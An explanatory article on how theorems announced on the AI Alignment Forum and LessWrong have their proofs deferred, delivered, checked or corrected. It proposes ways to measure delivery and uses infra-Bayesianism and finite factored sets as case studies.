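# Deferred and promised proofs in theorem announcements on the AI Alignment Forum

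## What a deferred proof is and how its fate can be measured

AI alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual side of research on how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Its researchers publish much of their work, including some theorems, on two linked websites, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A theorem is normally published with its proof, but on these sites researchers sometimes give only an outline, link to a second post, or say that the proof will follow.

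A result's announcement is the first public statement, in a post, comment or talk, that it holds. A proof is deferred if the announcement doesn't include it, and also promised if the author says it will come later. Some deferred proofs appear the same day, some take years, and some have yet to appear. Some come from someone other than the person who announced the theorem.

### The two forums

LessWrong is a public forum about rationality, philosophy and AI. Its team opened a narrower site, the Alignment Forum, in 2018, with a beta version on 10 July and an official launch on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the sister site EA Forum. The administrators reported in the Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, that by 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Only 50 to 100 people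 were members, who could post there without review.

Non-members write on LessWrong, or submit a piece and wait a few days for a decision. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator answered a complaint about this arrangement by describing a member as closer to a curator than to an author, because any member can promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can reply. Access to the Forum is fairly restricted, but the people who control it judge whether a contribution is relevant and good, and nobody has to read a proof line by line before a theorem is posted.

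Theorems matter most in agent foundations, the branch of the field that studies what agents are in general, apart from any particular AI system. Alex Altair, who works in it, describes in *Agent foundations* a routine of reading mathematics books, thinking hard and "trying to formulate and prove theorems", and sees no use for experiments in that work. This gives proofs unusual weight, since a result that its author does not expect to test has little else to support it. (One commenter objected at length that mathematics without experiments may have no bearing on real systems. That is a dispute about whether the theorems are useful, which a proof cannot settle.)

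At a refereed journal, specialists read the manuscript before publication, and an editor can hold it back until the proof is complete. The Alignment Journal, a refereed venue that researchers in the field were setting up in 2026, plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Its editors require proofs to be correct and treat the published article as a permanent version of record. On the Forum, any checking happens after publication, mostly in the comments. In the FAQ, "peer review" appears in quotation marks and means readers' votes.

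It is hard to know how much checking the comments provide. The journal's founders call feedback on the forums "extremely uneven and illegible" and think deep expert review is rare for all but the most popular work. They were making the case for their own venue, but a commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts …*, a LessWrong thread about how to review such work, also doubted that comments on either site engage well with details. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on one mathematical theory, lists a section of proofs from August 2020 with an estimated reading time of 46 minutes and no comments. The listing doesn't show whether anyone worked through the proofs in private.

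Authors can also change a post after publication. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) now has an "EDIT" near the top that advises against using the sequence as an introduction because its notation is obsolete, but notes that some of its results appear nowhere else. An author could likewise add a missing proof or condition, and the post would keep its original date. Unless the author marks the change, readers need an old copy of the page to find out when the proof was added.

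Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the Forum is for, and the FAQ supports two answers. The administrators welcome whatever a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, and by that standard it is normal to announce a theorem without a proof. They also hope that the site will serve as "the archive and library of the field", and missing proofs make it worse at that. The complaint about membership was partly about the same question, whether to compare the Forum with conference proceedings or with the conversation around a poster.

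### Forms of deferral

The simplest form of deferred proof is a promise to write it up later. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), John Wentworth, a theorist of "natural abstractions" (the summaries of the world that many different minds would supposedly arrive at), reported having found "a satisfying proof" of one of the theory's central mathematical claims. The post does not include the proof. "Writing up the proofs as a paper is currently on my todo list", Wentworth added. This is a soft commitment because it names a format but no date, so the proof can't be classed as overdue.

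An author might give a proof sketch, which outlines the main steps but leaves details or conditions unproved. Wentworth did this in *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?*, where the stated aim is to "sketch out one way to formalize this idea mathematically" and to show that it agrees with an earlier formalization. A sketch is more useful than a promise of a proof because a competent reader can try to complete it. It is also easier to mistake for a proof, particularly when the author calls the result a theorem and a later reader sees only that name.

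Sometimes the proof exists elsewhere. The infra-Bayesian posts of 2020 put long arguments into separate proof sections, and later writers can cite specific results in them. For example, *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets …* links its own corollary to "Proposition 5 in this proof section of the original infra-Bayesianism sequence" before expanding the argument. The reader only has to follow a link to find a proof deferred in this way. A proof in an appendix to the announcement itself does not count as deferred.

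An author may also leave the proof out without saying so. This form is the hardest to find because there is no phrase to search for. Conference papers omit proofs too. The Alignment Journal's policy on republication lists "adding proofs that were omitted from a conference paper" among the changes too small to justify a second article. The policy is sensible for a journal meant to publish new insight, but it also means that an author who later supplies an omitted proof should not expect much credit.

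Last, a result may reach the public only as a report of a conversation, as when somebody comments that a colleague has proved something, perhaps recalling the conditions from memory. *The Plan − 2022 Update* shows the difficulty with an argument rather than a theorem. Wentworth retells a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had made in person, and warns that this is "my takeaway from that discussion, not necessarily the point Eliezer intended". That warning is enough for an informal argument, but losing one word can make a true theorem false, so anyone trying to prove a second-hand theorem first needs its exact statement.

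### What a missing proof can hide

Suppose someone announces that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a limit. The statement is false, because the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1 but never converges. The error is easy to miss because the first examples that come to mind, such as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, do converge. Anyone who tried to write the proof would get stuck trying to show that the terms converge, and would either find the counterexample or add the condition that the sequence never decreases, which makes the theorem true.

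Real cases are less obvious, but writing out a proof has the same effect. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a short piece about one of Wentworth's results, starts by specifying that the theorem applies to random variables with finitely many possible values, arranged in a chain in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. A reader who wants to apply the theorem to something else, such as a continuous quantity like temperature, can then see that this proof does not cover it.

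A deferred proof can be a problem even when the theorem is true and its conditions are right, if only the author knows how to fill the gap. Other people can cite the result, but they can't adapt its proof to a related question or tell which assumptions they could drop. If the author moves on to other work, the argument may be lost. Early announcements are still useful because colleagues learn what to expect and can object before months go into a paper. An announcement may also attract a collaborator who enjoys writing proofs more than the author does. These benefits are largest when the author states clearly how much of the proof exists.

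### Verification status

Each result has a verification status, which describes how far its public support goes on a given date.

| Status | What is public |
| --- | --- |
| Announced | A statement that the result holds, without an argument for it |
| Sketched | The main steps, with details or conditions still unproved |
| Fully proved | Precise statements and every step, whether or not anyone has checked them |
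| Independently checked | A full proof, and a documented examination of it by someone other than its authors |
| Machine-checked | A proof in a formal language, each step of which a computer program has verified |
| Withdrawn | The author's retraction of the claim |
| Refuted | A counterexample, or another demonstration that the statement is false |

A result can skip statuses or return to an earlier one. A computer can check a proof that no human has refereed. An error in a proof doesn't refute the theorem, so the result goes back to "sketched" or "announced" until someone repairs the argument or finds a counterexample. Even a withdrawn theorem may turn out to be true. Machine-checking verifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the original post.

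"Independently checked" is the status that takes the most judgement to assign. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a new proof of a theorem by Wentworth and David Lorell, which its writer worked out "as an exercise to aid my own understanding". The new proof is good evidence for the theorem, arguably better than a comment saying that the original proof looks fine, but it leaves open whether the original proof contains a mistake. The most informative record includes who did the checking and exactly what they examined.

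### The delivery lag, and promises that are still open

The delivery lag is the time from the announcement to the first public full proof, whoever writes it. For example, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, ended the lag for several of Wentworth's results by giving formal proofs of them. A sketch does not end the lag, and neither does a proof of a noticeably weaker theorem, although such a proof is worth recording separately. If the full proof appears in a companion post on the same day as the announcement, the lag is zero.

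Lags are simple to state for proofs that have appeared. The trouble starts with the ones that have not. Take ten invented announcements, listed with their ages on the day somebody counts them:

| Announcement | Age in months | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | Full proof at once |
| B | 64 | Full proof after 1 month |
| C | 60 | Open |
| D | 55 | Full proof after 30 months |
| E | 48 | Full proof after 3 months |
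| F | 40 | Refuted after 5 months, before any proof |
| G | 36 | Full proof after 14 months |
| H | 20 | Full proof after 8 months |
| I | 10 | Open |
| J | 4 | Open |

Of the ten, six have full proofs, one is false and three are open, which gives a delivery rate of 60%. But this counts J as a failure, which seems harsh because J is only four months old. Leaving out the three open cases gives six out of seven, or 86%. Leaving out only F, because nobody can prove a false statement, gives six out of nine, or 67%. If all three open proofs eventually arrive, the rate for all ten will be 90%. All these figures are arithmetically correct, so a writer could choose one to praise or blame the ten authors.

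The date of the count matters as much. Thirty months earlier, announcements H, I and J had not been made, and D and G were still open. A count at that time would have given three proofs for seven announcements, or 43%, with no difference in anyone's behavior.

A fairer measure fixes the waiting time in advance. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of announcements at least *t* months old, and *D*(*t*) the number of those that received a full proof within *t* months. The delivery rate at *t* months is then

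*R*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) / *N*(*t*).

For *t* = 12, eight announcements are old enough (A to H) and four of them had a proof within the year, so *R*(12) is 50%. For *t* = 36, seven are old enough and five had a proof in time, so *R*(36) is 71%. New announcements no longer lower the rate, and a proof that appears in the third year does not raise *R*(12). However, I and J are excluded from both rates, and with only ten cases in total, changing one outcome moves the rate by more than ten percentage points.

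Average lags are misleading in a similar way, because they leave out the slowest cases until those proofs are delivered. The median lag of the six delivered proofs is five and a half months, but this excludes C, which has already been open for five years. Any average lag should therefore be reported with the number of open cases and their ages.

The delivery rate also doesn't measure whether the proofs are correct. An author can deliver a proof on time and a reader might find a counterexample a week later, so delivery and verification status need separate entries.

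### The absence of a census

Nobody appears to have published a count of promised proofs on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. Some individual cases are documented, but the way cases come to be documented makes them an unrepresentative sample.

Delivered proofs are easy to find because the posts containing them usually link back to the announcement, and refutations are easy to find because people discuss them. A promise that its author quietly dropped is harder to find, because it is only a sentence in an old post or comment that nobody has a reason to link to. Well-known theorems also attract readers who complete the sketches, while the same gap in an obscure theorem may never be filled. Both effects inflate the apparent delivery rate. If the ten announcements above were the famous ones among fifty, and only eight of the other forty ever received a proof, the true share would be fourteen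 out of fifty, or 28%, rather than the 60% found among the famous cases.

Bias can also run in the opposite direction. A search for phrases such as "on my todo list" finds promises that were still unkept when they were written, and misses theorems that were simply posted with a complete proof. Complaints about missing proofs also draw attention to the failures. It isn't obvious which bias is stronger in a given collection, and collecting more examples the same way would not remove it.

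A proper census would include every post and comment from a chosen year that states a new theorem, regardless of its reputation, and follow each one for the same number of months. The two sites share a database, so the first pass would be fairly quick. Deciding which of the results have a full proof would take a mathematician much longer, and for omitted proofs and reports of conversations it might be impossible from the text alone. Until someone does that work, individual cases can show that a proof took three years, that a stranger completed it, or that it failed, but not how common any of these outcomes is.

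## Infra-Bayesianism: proofs published at once in separate posts (2020 to 2025)

In August 2020, Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research agenda on the learning theory of AI alignment, published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making. They put the theorems in two long posts and the proofs in five others, and all seven went up within fifteen minutes. Some of the statements still needed correction.

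### Choosing by the worst case

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees for this procedure assume that one of the hypotheses describes the world exactly. That is a poor assumption when the world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents, because no hypothesis the agent has the resources to compute will fully describe such a world.

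Appel and Kosoy's answer in the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* is to let the agent learn some property of the world and stay ignorant of the rest. If the property is "every other bit is a 0", the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that have it. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set. It judges each policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, by the policy's expected utility under the least favorable member of the set, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

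choose *π* to maximize min over *μ* in *C* of E[*U* | *π*, *μ*],

where *C* is the set, *μ* a member of it, *π* the policy and *U* the utility. (The set also has to contain its own limits and mixtures.) The authors call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

Sets of distributions were already familiar from an older field called imprecise probability. The harder problem was how to update such a set on evidence, and the authors explain it with a game. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no odds on which. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The expected rewards before the toss are:

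| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the side shown | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent plans to say "tails" every time. A Bayesian who thought the two environments equally likely would be indifferent between that and naming the side shown, since both average 0.625.

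Now suppose the coin shows heads. From this point on, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan. To keep following it, the agent has to remember what the tails branch contributed to the original expectation, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added, and the heads branch weighted by its probability of one half, saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent still prefers to say "tails", as it planned.

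A hypothesis in the full theory is therefore a set of pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a measure (like a probability distribution, but its total need not be 1) and *b* is the remembered utility. The value of a reward function *f* is the smallest *m*(*f*) + *b* over the set, where *m*(*f*) is the total of *f* weighted by *m*. Much of the rest of the posts is an attempt to rebuild probability theory on these sets.

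### The proof posts

The work took five months. It began as a plan to condense some of Kosoy's earlier posts into one short piece, but the older idea failed when Kosoy and Appel worked through the details. Kosoy then found a construction to replace it. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote everything up and turned proof sketches into proofs.

Appel and Kosoy kept the same format afterwards. Appel published a long continuation in December 2020 and a shorter one in March 2021, each with its own proof posts. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) then extended the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, with the proofs in two posts labeled as an appendix. The figures below come from two LessWrong indexes, the index of infra-Bayesian posts and *Formal Proof*.

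| Date | Subject | Main posts: minutes (comments) | Proof posts: minutes | Comments on proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 August 2020 | Basic theory; decision theory | 29 (20); 39 (7) | 26, 14, 36, 46, 31 | 0 |
| 16 December 2020 | Further theory | 61 (1) | 25, 20, 17, 17, 21, 23, 20, 18 | 0 |
| 28 March 2021 | Links to domain theory | 33 (3) | 23, 21 | 0 |
| 30 November 2021 | Physicalism | 42 (24) | 21, 25 | 0 |

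That makes seventeen proof posts with a total estimated reading time of 404 minutes, though proofs take longer to read than such estimates assume. The eight from December cover 58 numbered propositions. In August and December the proofs went up a few minutes before the main posts, presumably so that the links would work from the start. Appel attached five more proof posts to another long article in April 2021.

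None of the seventeen proof posts received a comment, while the main posts in the table received 55 and the introduction another 62. This is limited evidence that readers neglected the proofs, because someone who finds a mistake may well report it under the main post, where others will see it, or write to the author.

### From a statement to its proof

A reader who wants to check one of these results has to move between posts a fair amount. Proposition 2.16 of the physicalism work, for example, concerns the "bridge transform", which takes an agent's joint beliefs about the outputs of computations and the state of the physical world, and produces beliefs about which computations the world is running. Suppose the agent wants to forget the second of two groups of computations. It can do so before the transform or after it, or it can treat the second group as part of the physical world, transform,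 and then forget. According to the proposition, these three routes give nested sets, and forgetting first gives the largest.

The statement appears in the main post and again in the second proof post, where Kosoy gets one of the two inclusions as a corollary. The reader has to go back to the first proof post for Lemma 1, which turns the condition for belonging to a bridge transform into a comparison of expected values. The later arguments rely on this lemma throughout, usually without a citation.

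Lemma 1 depends in turn on a theorem called LF-duality, and readers are referred to the December 2020 continuation for it. Any set of pairs (*m*, *b*) defines a rule that assigns each function *f* its worst-case value. LF-duality is the converse theorem that any rule satisfying certain conditions comes from some set of pairs. Mathematicians can therefore work with whichever of the two is easier. Physicalism needs a version of the theorem with largest values in place of smallest. The original version, for the basic theory, is proved in an August 2020 post with "LF-duality" in its title. The proofs for the December version are spread over that month's eight posts. Appel opened the first by advising readers to get in touch before attempting it, because the proofs had had little editing.

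So Proposition 2.16 depends on at least five posts and nearly a year of work. All of the posts were public, but checking the proposition's own proof, however carefully, verifies only the last step of the argument.

### Errors found after publication

One reader went through the basic theory line by line. Its first proposition required the map from (*m*, *b*) to *m*(*f*) + *b* to be continuous for any fixed continuous function *f*. The reader objected that this fails when *f* is the cube root function on the interval from 0 to 1.

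A numerical example confirms the objection. The post measures distance by how much weight has to move and how far, so a measure with weight +10 at the point 0.001 and −10 at 0 is only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 away from having no weight anywhere. But the cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, so *m*(*f*) is 10 × 0.1 = 1. With weights of +100 at 0.000001 and −100 at 0, the distance shrinks to 0.0001 and *m*(*f*) is still 1. The measures approach zero while *m*(*f*) stays at 1, which could not happen if *m*(*f*) depended continuously on *m*.

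The reader thought the map should still be continuous on the pairs the theory uses, where *b* limits how much negative weight a measure can have. The same comment corrected two statements about the space of measures and the range of a function in Theorem 5. These problems all look repairable. The comment is the clearest independent check in the public record of the 2020 posts. It appeared under the main post, and the proof posts have no comments.

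Appel found a more serious error without outside help. The extended version of LF-duality was supposed to hold for rules that satisfy four conditions, roughly as follows:

- a larger function never gets a smaller value;
- a mixture of two functions gets at least the same mixture of their values;
- the constant function 0 gets a value of at least 0;
- the value never changes by more than the function does.

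One rule that satisfies all four conditions assigns each function on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … its lower limit, the lowest level to which the function keeps returning arbitrarily far out. By LF-duality, some set of pairs should produce this rule, and Appel tried to work out which one.

No set of pairs (*m*, *b*) gives every function its lower limit as the worst-case value. Let *f*ₙ be the function that is 0 up to *n* and 1 from there on. Its lower limit is 1 for every *n*, while the constant function 0 has lower limit 0. To give the constant function the value 0, the set would have to contain a pair with *b* close to 0. But a measure with a finite total has very little weight far out, so for that pair *m*(*f*ₙ) + *b* also falls close to 0 as *n* grows, and the worst-case value of *f*ₙ can't stay at 1.

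Appel traced the fault to the proof's use of the wrong topology, meaning the wrong notion of when functions are close to each other. The theorem becomes correct with a fifth condition, which requires the rule to behave continuously as functions decrease toward a limit. On a compact space, such as a finite set or a closed interval, the wrong and right topologies agree, so this fault doesn't arise. Whether it affects a later result therefore depends on the spaces that result uses.

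Appel announced the repair in a post of about 15 pages and offered the 115 pages of proofs on request. The original theorem had a published proof but was wrong, so by the statuses defined earlier, LF-duality on general spaces went from "fully proved" to "refuted". The corrected version is classed as "announced" because its proof was deferred.

Publishing the first proof in full let Appel say which step had failed and why, and let other people judge whether their own results depended on that step. Still, the error had been public since December 2020, in a post with one comment.

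### Reading groups, exercises and revisions

The introduction warned of "the math textbook issue", meaning that each concept builds on several new ones before it, so nobody could take in the sequence at one sitting. It invited readers to a group readthrough on a chat server called MIRIxDiscord, where the authors would answer questions and hoped to find collaborators.

Other people tried to make the theory easier to understand. According to LessWrong's index, Adam Shimi published a 24-minute explanation, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021. A set of exercises and a beginners' video series followed in September 2022. In March 2023 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of natural abstractions, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. His offer suggests that a capable mathematical reader still wanted another explanation after two and a half years of them.

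These efforts may have included a good deal of checking. Solving an exercise requires proving something, and a group that reads a proof aloud will often notice a missing case, though it may instead spend the session on notation. None of these activities seems to have produced a public record of who examined which proof, so they aren't grounds for classifying a result as "independently checked".

The authors meanwhile changed their minds about how to present the material. By April 2021, Appel regarded the August 2020 decision-theory post as rather embarrassing, overloaded with technical conditions because it had come out as soon as it could be written. Appel thought the basic theory of measures had held up better.

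The 2020 framework had no direct way to express decision problems in which an environment predicts the agent's policy. The "Nirvana trick" worked around this by giving each candidate environment a fixed prediction and granting the agent a state of enormous reward, called Nirvana, if it ever defied that prediction. Murphy, who wants the agent to do badly, would then avoid every environment whose prediction was wrong. In a later review appended to the introduction, a co-author called the trick a "weird hack that happens to work" and reported that it now followed naturally from a cleaner version of the mathematics. The co-author also mentioned a "living textbook" in progress that would explain everything from scratch. A commenter asked whether there was a public version to include in a curriculum.

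### What Gelb's sequence proves again

The introduction's notice about obsolete notation refers newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence by Brittany Gelb that appeared between May and December 2025. It opens with the motivation for the theory and a summary of ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The third part introduces infra-Bayesian hypotheses, limited for simplicity to credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. In the pairs described above, every *m* is then a true probability distribution and every *b* is zero. The fourth part covers decision processes in which credal sets describe the uncertainty about the chances of moving from one state to another. The fifth goes beyond credal sets to treat Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles about agents whose choices others can predict.

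Gelb kept the 2020 format of putting proofs in separate posts. The four proof posts have reading times of 9, 10, 3 and 2 minutes, and none has comments on LessWrong. Three appeared within two minutes of their main posts, and the other, on credal sets, appeared about fourteen hours before its main post.

In that one Gelb expands the old three-phase proof of Proposition 5, and also proves that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis depends continuously on the agent's policy. If two policies agree up to time *T*, whatever happens afterwards can make a difference of at most *γ*ᵀ, where *γ* is a discount factor below 1, so the difference approaches zero as *T* grows. Gelb, a mathematician who was not one of the original authors, has thus rebuilt part of the theory from scratch in current notation.

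That part is small, though, since Gelb's proof posts take 24 minutes to read and the seventeen earlier ones take 404. The sequence also reports known regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while it learns, for some of its decision processes. But its outline doesn't include the general duality theorem or physicalism. Anyone who needs results that are only in the old posts must still learn the old notation and find out which statements have since changed.

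### A gap with a label on it

*Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a short post dated July 2023 in LessWrong's index, presents a logic for describing infra-Bayesian hypotheses and a higher-order version whose formulas can also be about properties and functions. A logic needs rules for which formulas are allowed and a semantics, which assigns each formula a mathematical meaning. The post shows another way to publish unfinished theory, since its authors state openly that they know of no working semantics for the higher-order version.

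This is a larger gap than a missing proof, because a theorem about the formulas can't be true or false until they have a meaning. It is also much easier to handle, because a researcher who wants to use the higher-order logic learns at once that it isn't ready and what it lacks. Someone who relied on LF-duality in early 2021 had a named theorem, a published proof and no reason to suspect that a condition was missing.

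## Results released in instalments: finite factored sets (2021) and UDT 1.01 (2024)

Appel and Kosoy published their theorems and proofs within minutes of each other. When an author instead releases a theory over several months, early readers may see a theorem before its proof. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, released finite factored sets this way in 2021 and supplied the main proof within about four months. In 2024 Appel began a ten-part series on decision theory called UDT 1.01. Its page listed five parts in December 2025.

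### Factoring a set of four numbers

Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference can often be used to infer from statistics which of several variables came first. But someone has to choose the variables beforehand, and the method works poorly when some of them are exact functions of others. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts from a finite set of possible worlds and considers every variable that can be defined on it.

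Take the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. A partition divides it into parts, so it works like a multiple-choice question about an unknown element. Three of its partitions are:

- Size: small {0, 1} or large {2, 3}
- Parity: even {0, 2} or odd {1, 3}
- Position: outer {0, 3} or inner {1, 2}

A factorization is a set of partitions, each with more than one part, such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one element. Size and Parity form a factorization, because "small and even" fits only 0, "small and odd" only 1, and so on. Size and Position form another, and so do Parity and Position. All three together do not, since no number is small, even and inner. The only other factorization is the single partition that separates all four numbers, for a total of four. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised that the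 standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences didn't have these counts, and added them in April 2021.

Now fix the factorization into Size and Parity. The history of a partition *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle *X*. Size and Parity each have only themselves as history, but Position needs both. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common:

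*X* ⊥ *Y* if and only if *h*(*X*) ∩ *h*(*Y*) = ∅.

Size is therefore orthogonal to Parity but not to Position. Garrabrant also uses histories to define an order in time, in which *X* is before *Y* if *h*(*Y*) contains all of *h*(*X*). Size is thus before Position.

Extra information can create a connection between orthogonal partitions. For example, if we know that the number is outer (0 or 3), we can infer its parity from its size. The history of *X* given a part *z* must therefore include any factors that *z* links to the factors that determine *X*. (Formally, if two elements of *z* swap their values for the factors in the history, the resulting elements must still be in *z*.) *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if their histories are disjoint given each part *z* of *Z*.

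### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's main result, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, links this definition to probability. Two partitions are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. In symbols, *X* ⊥ *Y* | *Z* if and only if

P(*x* ∩ *z*) · P(*y* ∩ *z*) = P(*x* ∩ *y* ∩ *z*) · P(*z*)

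for every such distribution P and all parts *x*, *y* and *z* of the three partitions.

The word "every" is essential. Suppose one coin decides the size of the number and another its parity. If both coins are fair, Size and Position happen to be independent, because half the numbers are small, half are outer, and the only small outer number, 0, has probability 0.25. If the parity coin instead gives an even number 60% of the time, Size and Position are no longer independent, because 0 now has probability 0.3 while the probabilities of "small" and "outer" still multiply to 0.25. Size and Parity stay independent however the coins are weighted.

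*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example but puts the bias on the wrong coin, since the result of an unfair coin is still independent of whether it matches a fair one. The slip affects none of the paper's theorems.

The proof in the 2021 paper turns events into polynomials. Write *s* and *l* for small and large, and *e* and *o* for even and odd. The number 0 becomes *se*, and an event becomes the sum of its elements, so the small numbers give *s*(*e* + *o*) and the whole set gives (*s* + *l*)(*e* + *o*). For the events "small" and "outer", with nothing to condition on, the two sides of the theorem's equation are

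*s*(*e* + *o*) · (*se* + *lo*) and *se* · (*s* + *l*)(*e* + *o*).

Dividing both by *s*(*e* + *o*) leaves *se* + *lo* and *se* + *le*. These are equal only when *o* = *e*, meaning the parity coin is fair. For "small" and "even", the two sides contain the same factors, so they are equal for all values of the letters.

In general, if the equation holds for every distribution, the difference between the two polynomials is zero for all positive values of the variables. Only the zero polynomial has that property, so the two sides are identical. Garrabrant then shows that the histories are disjoint, using the fact that a polynomial breaks into irreducible factors in only one way.

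### From the talk to the paper

Garrabrant (2021) posted the edited transcript of a talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, to the Alignment Forum on 23 May 2021, and MIRI (2021) published it on its blog the same day. The slides divide the talk into a short piece of combinatorics and a more philosophical main part. Garrabrant announced the fundamental theorem in the talk without proving it, but mentioned in the comments having a draft of the paper, so much of the missing proof was probably already written.

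The later posts followed the paper's order and its numbering of definitions and propositions. An index of the posts, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, gives 9 July as the date of the post on conditional orthogonality. The proof of the fundamental theorem needs that concept and comes after it, and the paper with the full proof appeared in September. The proof therefore came at least six weeks and at most about four months after the announcement.

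As with infra-Bayesianism, readers mostly discussed the introduction. The index shows 97 comments on the talk and two on the conditional orthogonality post. One comment on the talk corrected a mathematical error in the transcript, which described a partition in an example as orthogonal to itself when it should have said the partition was not. Only a partition with a single part can be orthogonal to itself, so the example would not have worked as written. Garrabrant agreed to fix it.

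Much of the other discussion was about whether "before" is the right word, which doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Suppose Bob looks into ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on fewer envelopes than Bob's, so it counts as "before" Bob's, even though she got it from him. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that it wasn't totally right to call this relationship causal, and Garrabrant gave several reasons for thinking of it as time.

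### The infinite case

Garrabrant didn't announce the theorem for infinite sets. A comment under the talk listed a version with finitely many factors, which may each have infinitely many parts, as an open problem, and the paper states it as a conjecture. No proof was promised, and readers could tell exactly what had been proved.

Garrabrant expected the theorem to fail for infinitely many factors. With infinitely many coin tosses, for example, *X* could be whether all the coins land heads and *Y* whether they all land tails. Both depend on every coin, so they should not count as orthogonal. But "all heads" can have a positive probability only if the coins far along the sequence are almost certain to land heads, and "all tails" only if they are almost certain to land tails. At least one of these events therefore has probability zero, which makes it independent of everything. So *X* and *Y*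 are independent in every allowed distribution without being orthogonal.

It is even unclear how to define history here. Changing a single toss never affects whether heads came up finitely often, so no individual coin is necessary to determine the answer. If a history contains only necessary factors, this question's history is empty and the question is orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant thought this might be acceptable, since the answer to such a question has probability 0 or 1 anyway by Kolmogorov's zero-one law.

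A follow-up post on LessWrong, *countable factored spaces*, avoids these cases by allowing only partitions that are topologically well behaved. With coin tosses, a yes-or-no question qualifies only if some fixed, finite group of coins settles it, which rules out "all heads". The rest of the theory then extends to countably many factors, but the writer could prove only one direction of the fundamental theorem, from orthogonality to independence. Garrabrant's argument for the other direction uses polynomials, and infinite sums of infinite products don't behave like polynomials. The post mentions the missing proof in its opening list of claims and invites readers to supply it.

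The same list includes a second-hand report that Daniel Filan, working separately, had extended the whole theory to countable sets, with the Forum user TurnTrout supplying several essential pieces of the fundamental theorem's proof. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, because infinitely many yes-or-no factors would need an element for every infinite sequence of answers, and there are uncountably many such sequences. Filan's theorem counts as announced based on this second-hand report alone.

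In *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces*, Matthias Mayer announced an extension of the theorem to any finite number of measurable factors, which may include continuous quantities such as temperature, and put the mathematics in a linked document. This is a natural form of Garrabrant's conjecture. Mayer also released the work in instalments, with separate posts on a counterexample, a well-defined history and the theorem. In the counterexample post, Mayer promised to show later that a suitable history exists, and then did so. One of the two comments on the theorem post is a request for more context from a reader who admitted to not quite understanding the result, so it can't count as an independent check.

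Mayer also explained the obstacle to allowing infinitely many factors. The measurable theory ignores events of probability zero, which works only if the distributions agree on which events those are. With infinitely many coins, they can disagree. If the coins are fair, the share of heads approaches 50% with probability 1, but if each coin lands heads 60% of the time, that event has probability 0. Mayer has since published another post, *A Theory of Structural Independence*, so this obstacle may have been overcome.

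| Setting | Factors | Fundamental theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite sets | Finitely many | Full proof by Garrabrant |
| Countable sets | Finitely many | Proof by Filan, as reported in *countable factored spaces* |
| Measurable spaces | Finitely many | Announced by Mayer, with the mathematics in a linked document |
| Compact metric spaces, well-behaved partitions only | Countably many | One direction, in *countable factored spaces* |

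The 2024 paper on factored space models, which Mayer co-wrote, still leaves the infinite case open three years later. Its definition of a factored space requires a finite set with finitely many finite factors. The paper restates the theory in terms of random variables, credits Garrabrant with the first proof of the theorem, and gives a proof by Mayer that Garrabrant and colleagues call more elegant.

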